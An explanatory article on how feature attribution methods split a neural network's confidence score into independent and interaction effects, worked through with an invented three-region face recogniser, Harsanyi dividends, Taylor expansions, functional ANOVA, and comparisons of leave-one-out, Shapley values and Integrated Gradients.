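# Independent and interaction effects in explaining neural network predictions, with face recognition as the example

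## Parts of a face that count alone and parts that count only together

Feature attribution methods in machine learning explain a neural network's output by crediting it to parts of the input. Suppose a network outputs a confidence of 0.70 that a photograph shows a certain person. An attribution method gives each part of the face an *attribution score*, a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the 0.70.

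Parts of a face can affect a face recognition network's confidence individually or in combination. The nose might raise the confidence by the same amount whatever else is visible. The eyes and the mouth might each have no effect alone but raise it a good deal when both are visible. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) calls what a part contributes by itself an *independent effect*, and what a group of parts contributes only when together an *interaction effect*. Most attribution methods report one number per part, so they have to combine both effects in that number, and they differ in how they do it.

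### What a face recognition network takes in and puts out

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network multiplies and sums these numbers through many layers, using weights fixed in training. The meaning of the numbers it outputs depends on the task. *Identification* finds out whose face a photograph shows by comparing it with a set of known people. *Verification* checks whether two photographs show the same person. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines the two tasks separately, describing identification as a comparison with a database of individuals and verification as "one-to-one".

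Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, trained a simple identification network that takes an image 112 pixels square and outputs 512 scores, one for each person in the training data. The training formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the 512 probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. Because this also happens with a stranger's face, the network cannot indicate that a face belongs to none of the 512 people. *ScoreShield* (2026) distinguishes closed-set identification, where the person is certain to be among those enrolled, from open-set identification, where the face may belong to someone unknown.

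Systems in practical use generally compare faces with one another instead. In the pipeline that the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes, software turns each face into a list of numbers, a template, and a usually simple piece of code takes two templates and produces a single number for how similar the faces are. The network in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, produces templates of 512 numbers (the match with the 512 people above is a coincidence). The benchmark measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two templates e₁ and e₂:

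similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the templates point in exactly the same direction. For verification, the system compares this number with a threshold to decide whether the faces match.

The system can also use this comparison to identify a face, by comparing it with every stored template and ranking the results. A diagram in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of mostly commercial algorithms by the US standards agency NIST, shows a search that returns Pat with a score of 3.142, Bob with 2.998 and Ben with 1.602. Such scores rank the candidates, but they are not probabilities.

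An attribution method can work with any of these outputs, as long as there is a single number to explain. This number, the *confidence score*, can be the probability for one named person or the similarity to one fixed reference photograph.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

A face recognition network's high confidence score might come from the shape of the face, or from a distinctive pair of glasses that someone else could wear. Attribution is a way to find out which, most commonly by hiding part of the image and measuring how the score changes.

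The investigator first divides the image into *regions*, such as the nose, the eyes and the mouth, and treats each as one input. The research literature calls any input a "feature", whether it is a region, a pixel or a spreadsheet column. *Masking* a region means replacing its pixels with filler values, called the *baseline*, which represent the region's absence. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used software to locate the key points of each part of the face, drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed them, and set every pixel inside it to zero.

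Many explanation methods remove parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 of them into one framework, which defines a method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output of the model to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The third choice is needed because masking produces so many scores. Each region of a photograph is either visible or hidden, so n regions give 2ⁿ versions, each with its own confidence score. Three regions give 8 versions, and twenty give more than a million.

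An image has too many pixels to test every combination of hidden and visible ones, so methods have to sample. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) used 500 random masks, each made of ten small square patches. They applied each mask to only one photograph of a pair and recorded the similarity. For each pixel, they then correlated the mask's value with the similarity across all 500 trials. A positive correlation marks a pixel where the two faces resemble each other, judging by the network's output, and a negative one marks a pixel where they differ. The resulting coloured map has one number per pixel and is easy to read, but it does not show whether a bright patch around the eyes would have stayed bright with the mouth hidden.

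### An invented recogniser with three regions

A made-up example small enough to write out in full makes the problem easier to see. Let *nose*, *eyes* and *mouth* each equal 1 when the region is visible and 0 when a mask hides it, and let the network's confidence that the photograph shows a particular person be

confidence = 0.10 + 0.20 × nose + 0.40 × eyes × mouth

Three regions give eight versions of the photograph, with these scores:

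| Visible regions | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| nose | 0.30 |
| eyes | 0.10 |
| mouth | 0.10 |
| nose and eyes | 0.30 |
| nose and mouth | 0.30 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.50 |
| nose, eyes and mouth | 0.70 |

Uncovering the nose raises the score by 0.20 in every context in the table. The score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 when the rest of the photograph is blank, when only the eyes are already visible, and when only the mouth is. When both the eyes and the mouth are visible, it rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

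The eyes, by contrast, raise the score only when the mouth is visible. They then add 0.40, with or without the nose. When the mouth is covered, uncovering the eyes leaves the score at 0.10 on a blank photograph and at 0.30 beside the nose. Likewise, the mouth adds 0.40 when the eyes are visible and nothing when they are covered.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes two measures of a feature's contribution. The standalone effect is how much the feature changes the output when it appears without the others, and the in-context effect is how much the output loses when only that feature is removed from the complete input. For the nose, both are 0.20. For the eyes, the standalone effect is 0 and the in-context effect is 0.40, a difference that a single attribution score hides. Oh measured how often scores hide such differences in real models of tabular data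 by labelling each feature according to whether the other features left its effect unchanged, strengthened it, weakened it or reversed it. In 45 to 57 per cent of pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, the two features had different labels.

Statisticians would call the eight-row table a factorial design, an experiment that covers every combination of its factors. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century crop trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted. Many researchers preferred to study one question at a time until Ronald Fisher insisted in the 1920s that only factorial experiments give information about interactions. With the invented recogniser, someone who uncovered one region at a time on a blank photograph would record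 0.30 for the nose and 0.10 each for the eyes and the mouth, and wrongly conclude that neither of these matters.

Tsang and colleagues say that features interact when the effect of one depends on the state of another. Multiplication, as in eyes × mouth, is the simplest form, but any joint effect that a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce also counts. An interaction can involve more than two features. Their example from image classification is a dog's ears, nose and eyes.

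All eight scores are invented, and the recogniser is much tidier than any trained network. The nose does not have to count alone. Deng and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a face recognition network in which the eye, nose and mouth form one group, so masking any of them removes the whole joint effect. Finding out whether the nose counts alone in a real network would take an experiment.

### Interaction in the model and correlation in the data

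An independent effect is a property of the function that turns a photograph into a score, whereas statistical independence is a property of a collection of data. Two quantities are statistically independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Two parts of a face can be statistically independent and still interact in their effect on the score, or be correlated and still have independent effects.

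Whether two regions interact in the recogniser's formula is separate from whether their visibility is correlated in the photographs. In street photographs where many people wear surgical masks, the visibility of the nose is strongly correlated with that of the mouth, because a mask covers both. The formula still has no term that joins them, and the nose adds 0.20 whether or not the mouth is visible. If people in the same photographs wear sunglasses regardless of whether they wear a mask, the visibility of the eyes is statistically independent of that of the mouth, but the eyes and mouth still interact in the formula. They also interact in the table of eight scores, where the visibility of each region is independent of the others because the table covers every combination exactly once.

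The effect of correlation is easy to mistake for an interaction. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) give an example with exam results in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. A student earns 4 points for doing the homework and 4 points for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do the homework, half study that long, and 75 per cent do both or neither. The points have a variance of 12. Homework alone explains 9 of that, and so do study hours alone. These add up to 18, more than the total, because each activity partly predicts the other. The rule is still a plain sum, with no interaction. König and colleagues then keep the same students but change the rule to one with an interaction, where doing either or both earns 8 points (less a constant). Each activity alone still explains 9, but together they explain 15.

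The variance explained by two features, separately and together, cannot always show whether they interact or are correlated. In another example, an interaction raises the variance they explain together by exactly as much as a correlation lowers it. Each feature alone then explains half the variance and both together explain all of it, the same result as with no interaction and no correlation.

König and colleagues measure how well features predict an outcome across a whole dataset. A narrower test is to mask parts of one photograph and record a trained network's score. Correlation in the data cannot change that result if the filler that replaces the masked parts stays fixed, but not every method uses fixed filler. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes some methods that average over a range of replacement values and others that train a separate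 model for each subset of features.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) shows how much the choice of replacement values can matter. In a test with a simple linear model, correlation between the features did not affect explanations that used a fixed baseline. When the replacement values instead followed the correlations in the data, a correlation of 0.9 gave every feature an equally high individual effect, including a feature that was pure noise. A fixed baseline cleanly separates individual effects from interactions. Under some other definitions, even the size of an interaction can depend on the data, as König and colleagues acknowledge of their own definition.

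### Interaction effects and human face perception

When eyes and mouth count only together, the effect loosely resembles what psychologists call *holistic processing*, the idea that people take in a face as an integrated whole. Psychologists do not agree on what the term means, as *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* notes. Much of the evidence comes from the composite face task, in which people judge whether one half of a face has changed while trying to ignore the other half. The irrelevant half is harder to ignore when the two halves line up.

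Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, point out that several mental mechanisms would produce that result. To tell these mechanisms apart, they measured response times to schematic faces that varied in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. In the best account, people processed the two halves one after the other on some trials and both at the same time on others. They found no evidence that people pool the halves into a single channel, which would be the strongest form of holism.

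An interaction effect is a much weaker claim than any of these. It describes only how a network's scores combine when parts of the face are masked, and it would hold for the invented recogniser however people recognise faces. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless borrow a term from research on human perception when they describe their network's results as evidence of holistic processing. Separate experiments are needed to settle whether networks respond to the layout of a face as people do. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) examined this by changing the distance between the eyes in some images, replacing the eyes with another person's in others, and comparing how far each change shifted the network's representation of the face.

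## Splitting a confidence score into independent and interaction effects

The invented recogniser's formula directly shows an independent effect of 0.20 for the nose and an interaction effect of 0.40 for the eyes and mouth together. A trained network has millions of weights and no such formula, but an investigator can still calculate both kinds of effect by recording the network's score for every combination of masked parts. The calculation comes from game theory, where the result is called the *Harsanyi dividend*.

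### Adding and subtracting masked scores

With the eyes and mouth visible and the nose hidden, the recogniser's confidence is 0.50. To find what the eyes and mouth add only as a pair, subtract the score with just the eyes visible (0.10) and the score with just the mouth visible (0.10). Each of these scores includes the 0.10 that the network gives a blank photograph. The subtraction has therefore removed that starting score twice when it was there only once, so it has to go back in:

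0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40

Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion-exclusion, and it works for a group of any size. For a group of regions S,

effect(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × score(T), summed over every subset T of S

where score(T) is the confidence with only the regions in T visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of regions in S and T. The subsets include the empty set and S itself. A score has a plus sign if T leaves out an even number of the group's regions and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. For a single region, the formula gives the score with that region visible minus the starting score, which is the independent effect. For two or more regions, it gives the interaction effect.

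| Group | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| nose | 0.30 − 0.10 | 0.20 |
| eyes | 0.10 − 0.10 | 0 |
| mouth | 0.10 − 0.10 | 0 |
| nose and eyes | 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 | 0 |
| nose and mouth | 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 | 0 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.40 |
| nose, eyes and mouth | 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 | 0 |

The two effects that differ from zero are the two coefficients in the recogniser's formula.

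Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, list a property of the dividend that helps explain the three-way effect in the last row. When a region joins a group, the enlarged group's effect equals the old group's effect with the new region visible throughout, minus its effect with the new region hidden throughout. With the nose hidden, the joint effect of the eyes and mouth is 0.40. With the nose visible, it is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.40, so the three-way effect is zero. If uncovering the nose had raised the joint effect to 0.45, the three-way effect would have been 0.05.

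Each of the eight scores in the table equals the starting score of 0.10 plus the effects of all groups whose members are all visible. The score stays at 0.10 for a blank photograph, the eyes alone or the mouth alone. The nose raises it to 0.30, whether it appears alone, with the eyes or with the mouth. The eyes and mouth together give 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, and the complete face gives 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.70.

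### Why no other set of effects fits the table

Li and Zhang call an explanation faithful if its effects rebuild every masked score in this way. Only one set of effects can do so for a given table, because each score adds only one unknown when we start with the blank photograph and work up to the complete one. The blank photograph's score is the starting score. When only the nose is visible, no other group is complete, so the nose's effect must be 0.30 − 0.10. The effects of the eyes and the mouth are found the same way. When the eyes and mouth are both visible, their separate effects are already known, so the pair's effect must be whatever is still needed to reach 0.50. Once the effects of all the pairs are known, the complete photograph's score determines the three-way effect.

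The inclusion-exclusion formula gives this one solution for any number of regions. We can check this by adding up the effects of all the groups inside some visible set T and counting how often the score of a smaller set L inside T appears in the total. It appears once for each group that contains L and lies within T, with a plus or minus sign depending on the group's size. Half of those groups give a plus and half a minus, because any nonempty set has as many even-sized subsets as odd-sized ones. The score of L therefore cancels, leaving only the score of T.

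With n regions, there are 2ⁿ unknowns (the starting score and 2ⁿ − 1 effects), so 2ⁿ scores are needed to determine them. Every score matters because it influences the effect of each group that contains its visible regions. Suppose the recogniser's score with only the eyes visible were 0.15 instead of 0.10. Four effects would change, with that of the eyes becoming 0.05, that of the nose and eyes −0.05, that of the eyes and mouth 0.35, and that of all three regions 0.05.

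With twenty regions, calculating the effect of the whole group requires adding and subtracting all 1,048,576 scores. Calculating the effects of single regions and pairs requires only 211 scores, but these effects reproduce the score of the complete photograph only if the effects of all larger groups sum to zero.

The solution is unique only among sums of this form, in which a group contributes when all its members are visible. Li and Zhang give the example of the phrase "take it easy", which loses its meaning if any of the three words is missing. They also prove that a sum in which a group contributes when any of its members is visible can reproduce the same table exactly.

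### Effects as terms of a Taylor expansion

Deng, Zou and colleagues arrived at the same split through calculus. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, used it to compare seven attribution methods, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, extended the comparison to fourteen. Their starting point is the Taylor expansion, which represents a function near a chosen point as a sum of powers, using the function's derivatives at that point. If x is the photograph and b the baseline, each term of the expansion has the form

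coefficient × (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ × (x₂ − b₂)^κ₂ × … × (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

The exponents κ are whole numbers, and an exponent of zero means the term does not involve that input. Each term's coefficient is the matching partial derivative at b, divided by κ₁! × κ₂! × … × κₙ!.

A term that involves only one input, whatever its exponent, is part of that input's independent effect, while a term that involves several inputs is part of their interaction effect. The 2020 paper splits the second-order terms using the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. The diagonal entries, which are derivatives taken twice with respect to the same input, give the independent terms, and all other entries give the interaction terms.

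The joint effect of eye, nose and mouth that Deng and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper is a term of this kind:

c × (eye − baseline eye)² × (nose − baseline nose) × (mouth − baseline mouth)

If c is 0.05 and the eye, nose and mouth differ from their baseline values by 2, 1 and 3, the term c × eye² × nose × mouth contributes 0.05 × 4 × 1 × 3 = 0.60 to the score. Masking any of the three regions sets one factor to zero and removes the whole 0.60. Because the eye's difference is squared, doubling it quadruples the term, while doubling the nose's difference only doubles the term. The term still belongs to the group of all three regions, along with every other term that involves exactly these three, such as eye × nose × mouth. The group's interaction effect is the sum of all such terms.

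The exponent cannot be determined from a table of masked scores. The term equals 0.60 in the complete photograph and zero in the other seven versions, and a term without the square and with c = 0.10 would give the same eight numbers. Some attribution methods nevertheless use the exponents to divide an interaction effect.

Deng and colleagues' other example is a network that recognises a study room from three objects, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

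score = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

This function is already a polynomial, so its Taylor expansion around an empty room is the function itself. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the desk, lamp and book have an interaction effect of 2. Masking gives the same effects. The score is 5 when all three objects are present, 3 when the book is present but at least one other object is missing, and 0 when the book is absent. Inclusion-exclusion therefore gives an interaction effect of 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2 for the three objects.

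The book contributes to the score both alone and as part of a group, unlike any region in the invented recogniser. All three pairs have an effect of zero. For the book and desk, the calculation is 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0. An investigator who calculated effects only for single objects and pairs would account for 3 of the 5 points and find no interaction.

The split also depends on the point around which the expansion is made. The papers of 2020 and 2021 generally expand around the photograph, and the 2023 paper expands around the baseline. Around the complete face, the invented recogniser's formula becomes

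confidence = 0.70 + 0.20 × (nose − 1) + 0.40 × (eyes − 1) + 0.40 × (mouth − 1) + 0.40 × (eyes − 1) × (mouth − 1)

It produces the same eight scores as before, but the eyes now have their own term. Covering them lowers the score by 0.40, and this loss is an independent effect in the expansion because the mouth is unchanged. The change of viewpoint explains why the 2020 paper describes masking one input of a complete image as measuring only independent terms, while the 2023 paper finds that this also picks up every interaction effect involving that input.

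### Why the two calculations agree

A theorem in Deng and colleagues' 2023 paper connects the two routes. For any group of two or more inputs, all the Taylor terms that involve exactly that group sum to the group's Harsanyi dividend.

The proof relies on the uniqueness of the dividends. Masking a region sets it to its baseline value, so its difference from the baseline is zero and every Taylor term that involves it vanishes. The terms that involve only visible regions keep the values they had for the complete photograph. The masked score is therefore the starting score plus the Taylor sums of all groups that are fully visible. This holds for every possible mask, so the Taylor sums reproduce the whole table. Only one set of effects can do that, so the Taylor sums must be the dividends.

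The function e^(x+y) is simple enough to check by hand. With a baseline of x = y = 0 and an input of x = y = 1, its four masked scores are 1, e, e and e². The dividend of the pair is e² − 2e + 1, which is (e − 1)², or about 2.95. The Taylor series terms that involve both x and y also add up to (e − 1)², but there are infinitely many of them. The first, xy, contributes only 1, so stopping at the second order would miss about two thirds of the interaction.

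### Where the Taylor series breaks down

The proof assumes that the series adds up to the network's actual score, which is not true of many real networks. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* makes this assumption an explicit condition of its version of the theorem.

Image networks often use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its graph has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. Between such corners, a ReLU network's scores, before any final conversion into probabilities, are linear in its input, so their second and higher derivatives are zero. A Taylor expansion of the scores there has no interaction terms, even if the regions interact strongly.

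The invented recogniser can show how badly this fails. Replace its last part, 0.40 × eyes × mouth, with the ReLU expression

0.40 × max(0, eyes + mouth − 1)

The new expression equals 0.40 when both regions are visible and zero otherwise, so all eight scores stay the same, and the eyes and mouth still have a dividend of 0.40. However, the expression is flat near the blank photograph, so all its derivatives there are zero and the Taylor series gives an interaction effect of zero.

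Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks. They suggest gaining insight into ReLU networks by studying networks that use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. But smoothness does not guarantee that the series converges. Sao (2026) explains in *Ghosts of Softmax* that the series for softplus around zero converges only for x between −π and π. The limit is π because 1 + eˣ equals zero at the complex number x = iπ, which is π away from zero. At x = 6, softplus is about 6.00, but the series gives 8.19 up to the second power, 1.44 up to the fourth, 17.64 up to the sixth and −26.62 up to the eighth.

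Making softplus sharper worsens this problem. As k grows, log(1 + e^(kx))/k gets closer to ReLU, but its series converges only within π/k of zero. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) reports similar behavior for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, whose range of convergence around zero shrinks towards nothing as its slope increases.

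Deng and colleagues tested their Taylor formulas for seven attribution methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. They calculated attribution scores from first- and second-order terms and compared them with the scores the methods produced. For second-order polynomial models, which such an expansion represents exactly, the average error was at most 0.16 per cent and came from numerical integration. For small networks with sigmoid functions, it was at most 2.69 per cent. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers left out ReLU networks and created each baseline by adding random noise to the image. Such a baseline is probably much closer to the original image than a face with its eyes blacked out would be, and low-order expansions work best over short distances.

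None of this affects the dividends, because inclusion-exclusion uses no derivatives. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, for inputs that vary continuously, the inclusion-exclusion formula gives the only split that satisfies four conditions, even if the function is not smooth. First, the effects must add up to the total change in the output. Second, a group must have no effect if one of its members never influences the output. Third, a group must have no effect if the output stays constant when only its members vary and everything else remains at the baseline. Fourth, adding a function in which a group has no effect must not change that group's effect.

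One of their examples is the function a + bx² + c sin y + dxy², with a baseline of zero for both variables. Holding y at zero and subtracting the baseline value a leaves bx², the independent effect of x. Doing the same with x at zero leaves c sin y, the independent effect of y. Subtracting a and both independent effects from the full function leaves the interaction effect, dxy². The calculation gives each effect as a function, which shows how the effect changes as the inputs vary. It would work equally well if the original function had corners.

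Later in the paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do rely on Taylor series, and they assume that the series for every analytic function, including softplus, converges over the whole range of inputs. The softplus example shows that its series converges only near the point of expansion. Their uniqueness proof does not depend on this assumption.

### Different mechanisms behind the same scores

Any eight numbers, even random ones, can be split exactly into a starting score and seven effects. So the fact that the effects reproduce a network's scores exactly is not evidence that the network contains a component that detects eyes and mouths together.

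The invented recogniser could produce its 0.40 in several ways. It could multiply the eyes by the mouth, use the ReLU expression above, or take the smaller of the two values. All three give the same table when each region is either fully visible or fully hidden. They differ if the investigator fades both regions halfway to the baseline, so that each has a value of 0.5. Multiplication then contributes 0.10, the smaller value 0.20, and the ReLU expression nothing. Partial fading can therefore distinguish these three mechanisms, but others might still give identical results on the faded photographs.

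*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard for a faithful explanation than Li and Zhang do. The explanation's stages have to match those of the network's computation, so that a researcher could locate them in the layers. An explanation that produces the right outputs with a different algorithm fails this test. A table of dividends has no stages to compare with the layers, so researchers would have to experiment on the network's internal parts to establish how it computes its score.

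The signs of the effects can also mislead. Researchers often read a positive interaction as synergy, where features add more together than separately, and a negative one as redundancy, where they carry overlapping evidence. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) challenges this reading with a rule that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With a baseline of three zeros and an input of three ones, inclusion-exclusion gives each single input an effect of 1, each pair an effect of −2 and the whole group an effect of 4. These add up to the correct output, since 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. But the −2 does not mean that two inputs carry the same evidence, because changing either one alone flips the output. The paper proves that no index with a single number per group can record unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once.

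### From coalitions to functional ANOVA

The dividend is named after the economist John Harsanyi. In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), he modelled bargaining among players who can form coalitions, with the members of each coalition negotiating dividends. A coalition's total dividend is what it can earn beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The formula does not require bargaining, so it can be applied to face recognition, where the regions are the players, a set of visible regions is a coalition, and the confidence score is what the coalition earns.

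Statisticians had already developed a closely related method, functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which dates back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. It splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each variable and an interaction effect for each group of variables. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives a general formula for such decompositions in which the user chooses how to remove a variable. Fixing the variable at a chosen value, as masking with a fixed baseline does, gives the anchored decomposition. Averaging over the variable's possible values gives functional ANOVA.

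The choice changes the effects considerably. If the eight versions of the photograph are equally common, the recogniser's average score is 0.30. The average is 0.40 among the four versions in which the nose is visible, so the nose has a main effect of 0.10. The average is also 0.40 when the eyes are visible and when the mouth is visible, so each of these has a main effect of 0.10 too. When the eyes and mouth are both visible, the average is 0.60, so by inclusion-exclusion their interaction effect is 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.10. The remaining effects are zero.

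The complete face again scores 0.70, now the sum of 0.30 and four effects of 0.10. The eyes have no independent effect with a fixed baseline, but with averaging their effect equals the nose's, because half of the photographs include the mouth, which completes the pair. Both decompositions are exact, and each is unique for its table of scores. As *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes, the decomposition depends on the *value function*, the rule that assigns a score to each set of visible features.

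Averaging has an advantage for describing a whole collection of photographs. In functional ANOVA, each effect averages to zero over any variable it involves. This condition makes the decomposition unique, according to *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017). If the variables are statistically independent, the variances of the effects also add up to the variance of the score. The recogniser's eight scores have a variance of 0.04, and the nose, the eyes, the mouth and the eyes-mouth interaction each contribute 0.01.

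When the variables are correlated, as in the surgical mask example, the effects can overlap statistically, and their variances no longer have to add up to the total.

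## How attribution methods divide an interaction effect

The invented recogniser's confidence rises by 0.60 from the blank photograph to the complete face. Of this, 0.20 is the nose's independent effect and 0.40 is the interaction effect of the eyes and mouth. An attribution method that reports one number per region can divide the 0.40 between the eyes and the mouth, give all of it to each of them, or leave it out.

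Deng and colleagues proved that fourteen existing methods differ mainly in this choice. They write the attribution score of region i as a weighted sum:

attribution(i) = Σ w(i, j) × independent effect of j + Σ w(i, S) × interaction effect of S

The first sum runs over all regions j and the second over all groups S of two or more regions. The weight w(i, j) is the share of region j's independent effect that goes to region i, and w(i, S) is the share of the group's interaction effect that goes to region i. Earlier attempts at unification covered four to six methods each. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) uses game theory to reach a similar result, in which each method is a weighted sum of Harsanyi dividends.

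The formula by itself rules out very little, because almost any set of numbers fits it if the weights can change with the network and the photograph. The result is informative because Deng and colleagues derived specific weights for each method.

### Revealing or hiding one region at a time

The simplest procedure uncovers each region alone on a blank photograph. This measures only independent effects, so the nose gets 0.20, the eyes and mouth get nothing, and two thirds of the rise is left unexplained.

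The opposite procedure starts with the complete face and masks one region. The fall in the score is the leave-one-out effect, which Deng and colleagues list under the name Occlusion-1:

leave-one-out(i) = score(all regions) − score(all regions except i)

For the nose, this is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. For the eyes and the mouth, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 each. The three scores add up to 1.00, although the confidence rose by only 0.60.

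The excess comes from counting the interaction effect twice. Masking the eyes removes only their independent effect and the interaction effect of every group that includes them. The leave-one-out effect therefore gives each region the whole interaction effect of every group it belongs to, so summing these effects counts the interaction effect of a three-part group three times. In the study-room example, where the score is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each. These add up to 9, but the score is 5.

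Two of the fourteen methods are variations on this procedure. Prediction Difference repeats it with many fillers and averages the results. Occlusion-patch masks a square of pixels and scores every pixel in the square by the resulting fall in the network's output. A pixel that the network ignores can therefore get a high score because of its neighbours, which Deng and colleagues count as a mistake. This objection doesn't apply if the investigator treats the whole square, rather than each pixel, as an input, because the square's score is then an ordinary leave-one-out effect.

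### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from imagining that the regions appear one at a time in a random order. Each region gets the amount by which the score rises when it appears, averaged over all the possible orders. With three regions there are six:

| Order of appearance | Nose adds | Eyes add | Mouth adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nose, eyes, mouth | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| nose, mouth, eyes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
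| eyes, nose, mouth | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| eyes, mouth, nose | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| mouth, nose, eyes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| mouth, eyes, nose | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same regions come before region i:

Shapley(i) = Σ [|T|! × (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!] × [score(T and i) − score(T)]

Here n is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the regions in T appear before i.

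The table also shows why the eyes and mouth get equal shares. Their interaction effect arrives when the second of the two appears, and each of them is second in half the orders. In a larger group, the effect arrives with the last member, and every member is equally likely to be last. Each therefore gets 1/|S| of the effect:

Shapley(i) = independent effect of i + Σ (interaction effect of S) / |S|

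with the sum over all groups S that contain i. In the study room, the desk and lamp get 2/3 each and the book gets 3 + 2/3, which add up to 5.

The exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ masked scores for n features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, puts the practical limit at about twenty features. With more features, an investigator can estimate the result by sampling random feature orders. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

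The three procedures can give the same region scores with different signs. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* applies them to a language model that rates the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the rating when it appears alone. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are positive because "but" has positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

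### Fading the whole face in

Integrated Gradients uses photographs between the blank one and the complete one. It fades all the regions in together and, at each stage, uses derivatives to measure how quickly the output would change if only one input changed. With x for the photograph and b for the baseline, the formula is

Integrated Gradients(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b)) dt

Suppose all three regions in the invented recogniser have faded in to strength t. The derivative with respect to the eyes is 0.40 × mouth, or 0.40t, which averages 0.20 as t goes from 0 to 1. The eyes therefore score 0.20, and so does the mouth. The derivative with respect to the nose is 0.20 throughout, so the nose also scores 0.20. Integrated Gradients thus gives the same three scores as the Shapley value.

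They stop agreeing if the eyes enter the formula as a square:

confidence = 0.10 + 0.20 × nose + 0.40 × eyes² × mouth

All eight masked scores stay the same because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, so the leave-one-out effects and Shapley values don't change either. But for Integrated Gradients, the derivative with respect to the eyes is now 0.80 × eyes × mouth, or 0.80t², which averages 0.267. The derivative with respect to the mouth is 0.40 × eyes², or 0.40t², which averages 0.133. The two attributions still add up to 0.40, but the eyes get twice as much as the mouth.

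Integrated Gradients divides a Taylor term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. If input i has the exponent κᵢ, taking the derivative multiplies the term by κᵢ, and averaging over t divides it by the sum of all the exponents, so input i gets the fraction κᵢ / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that divides such terms in proportion to the exponents and meets two conditions: the attributions of a sum of functions must equal the sum of their attributions, and the attributions of a function's Taylor approximations must approach those of the function itself.

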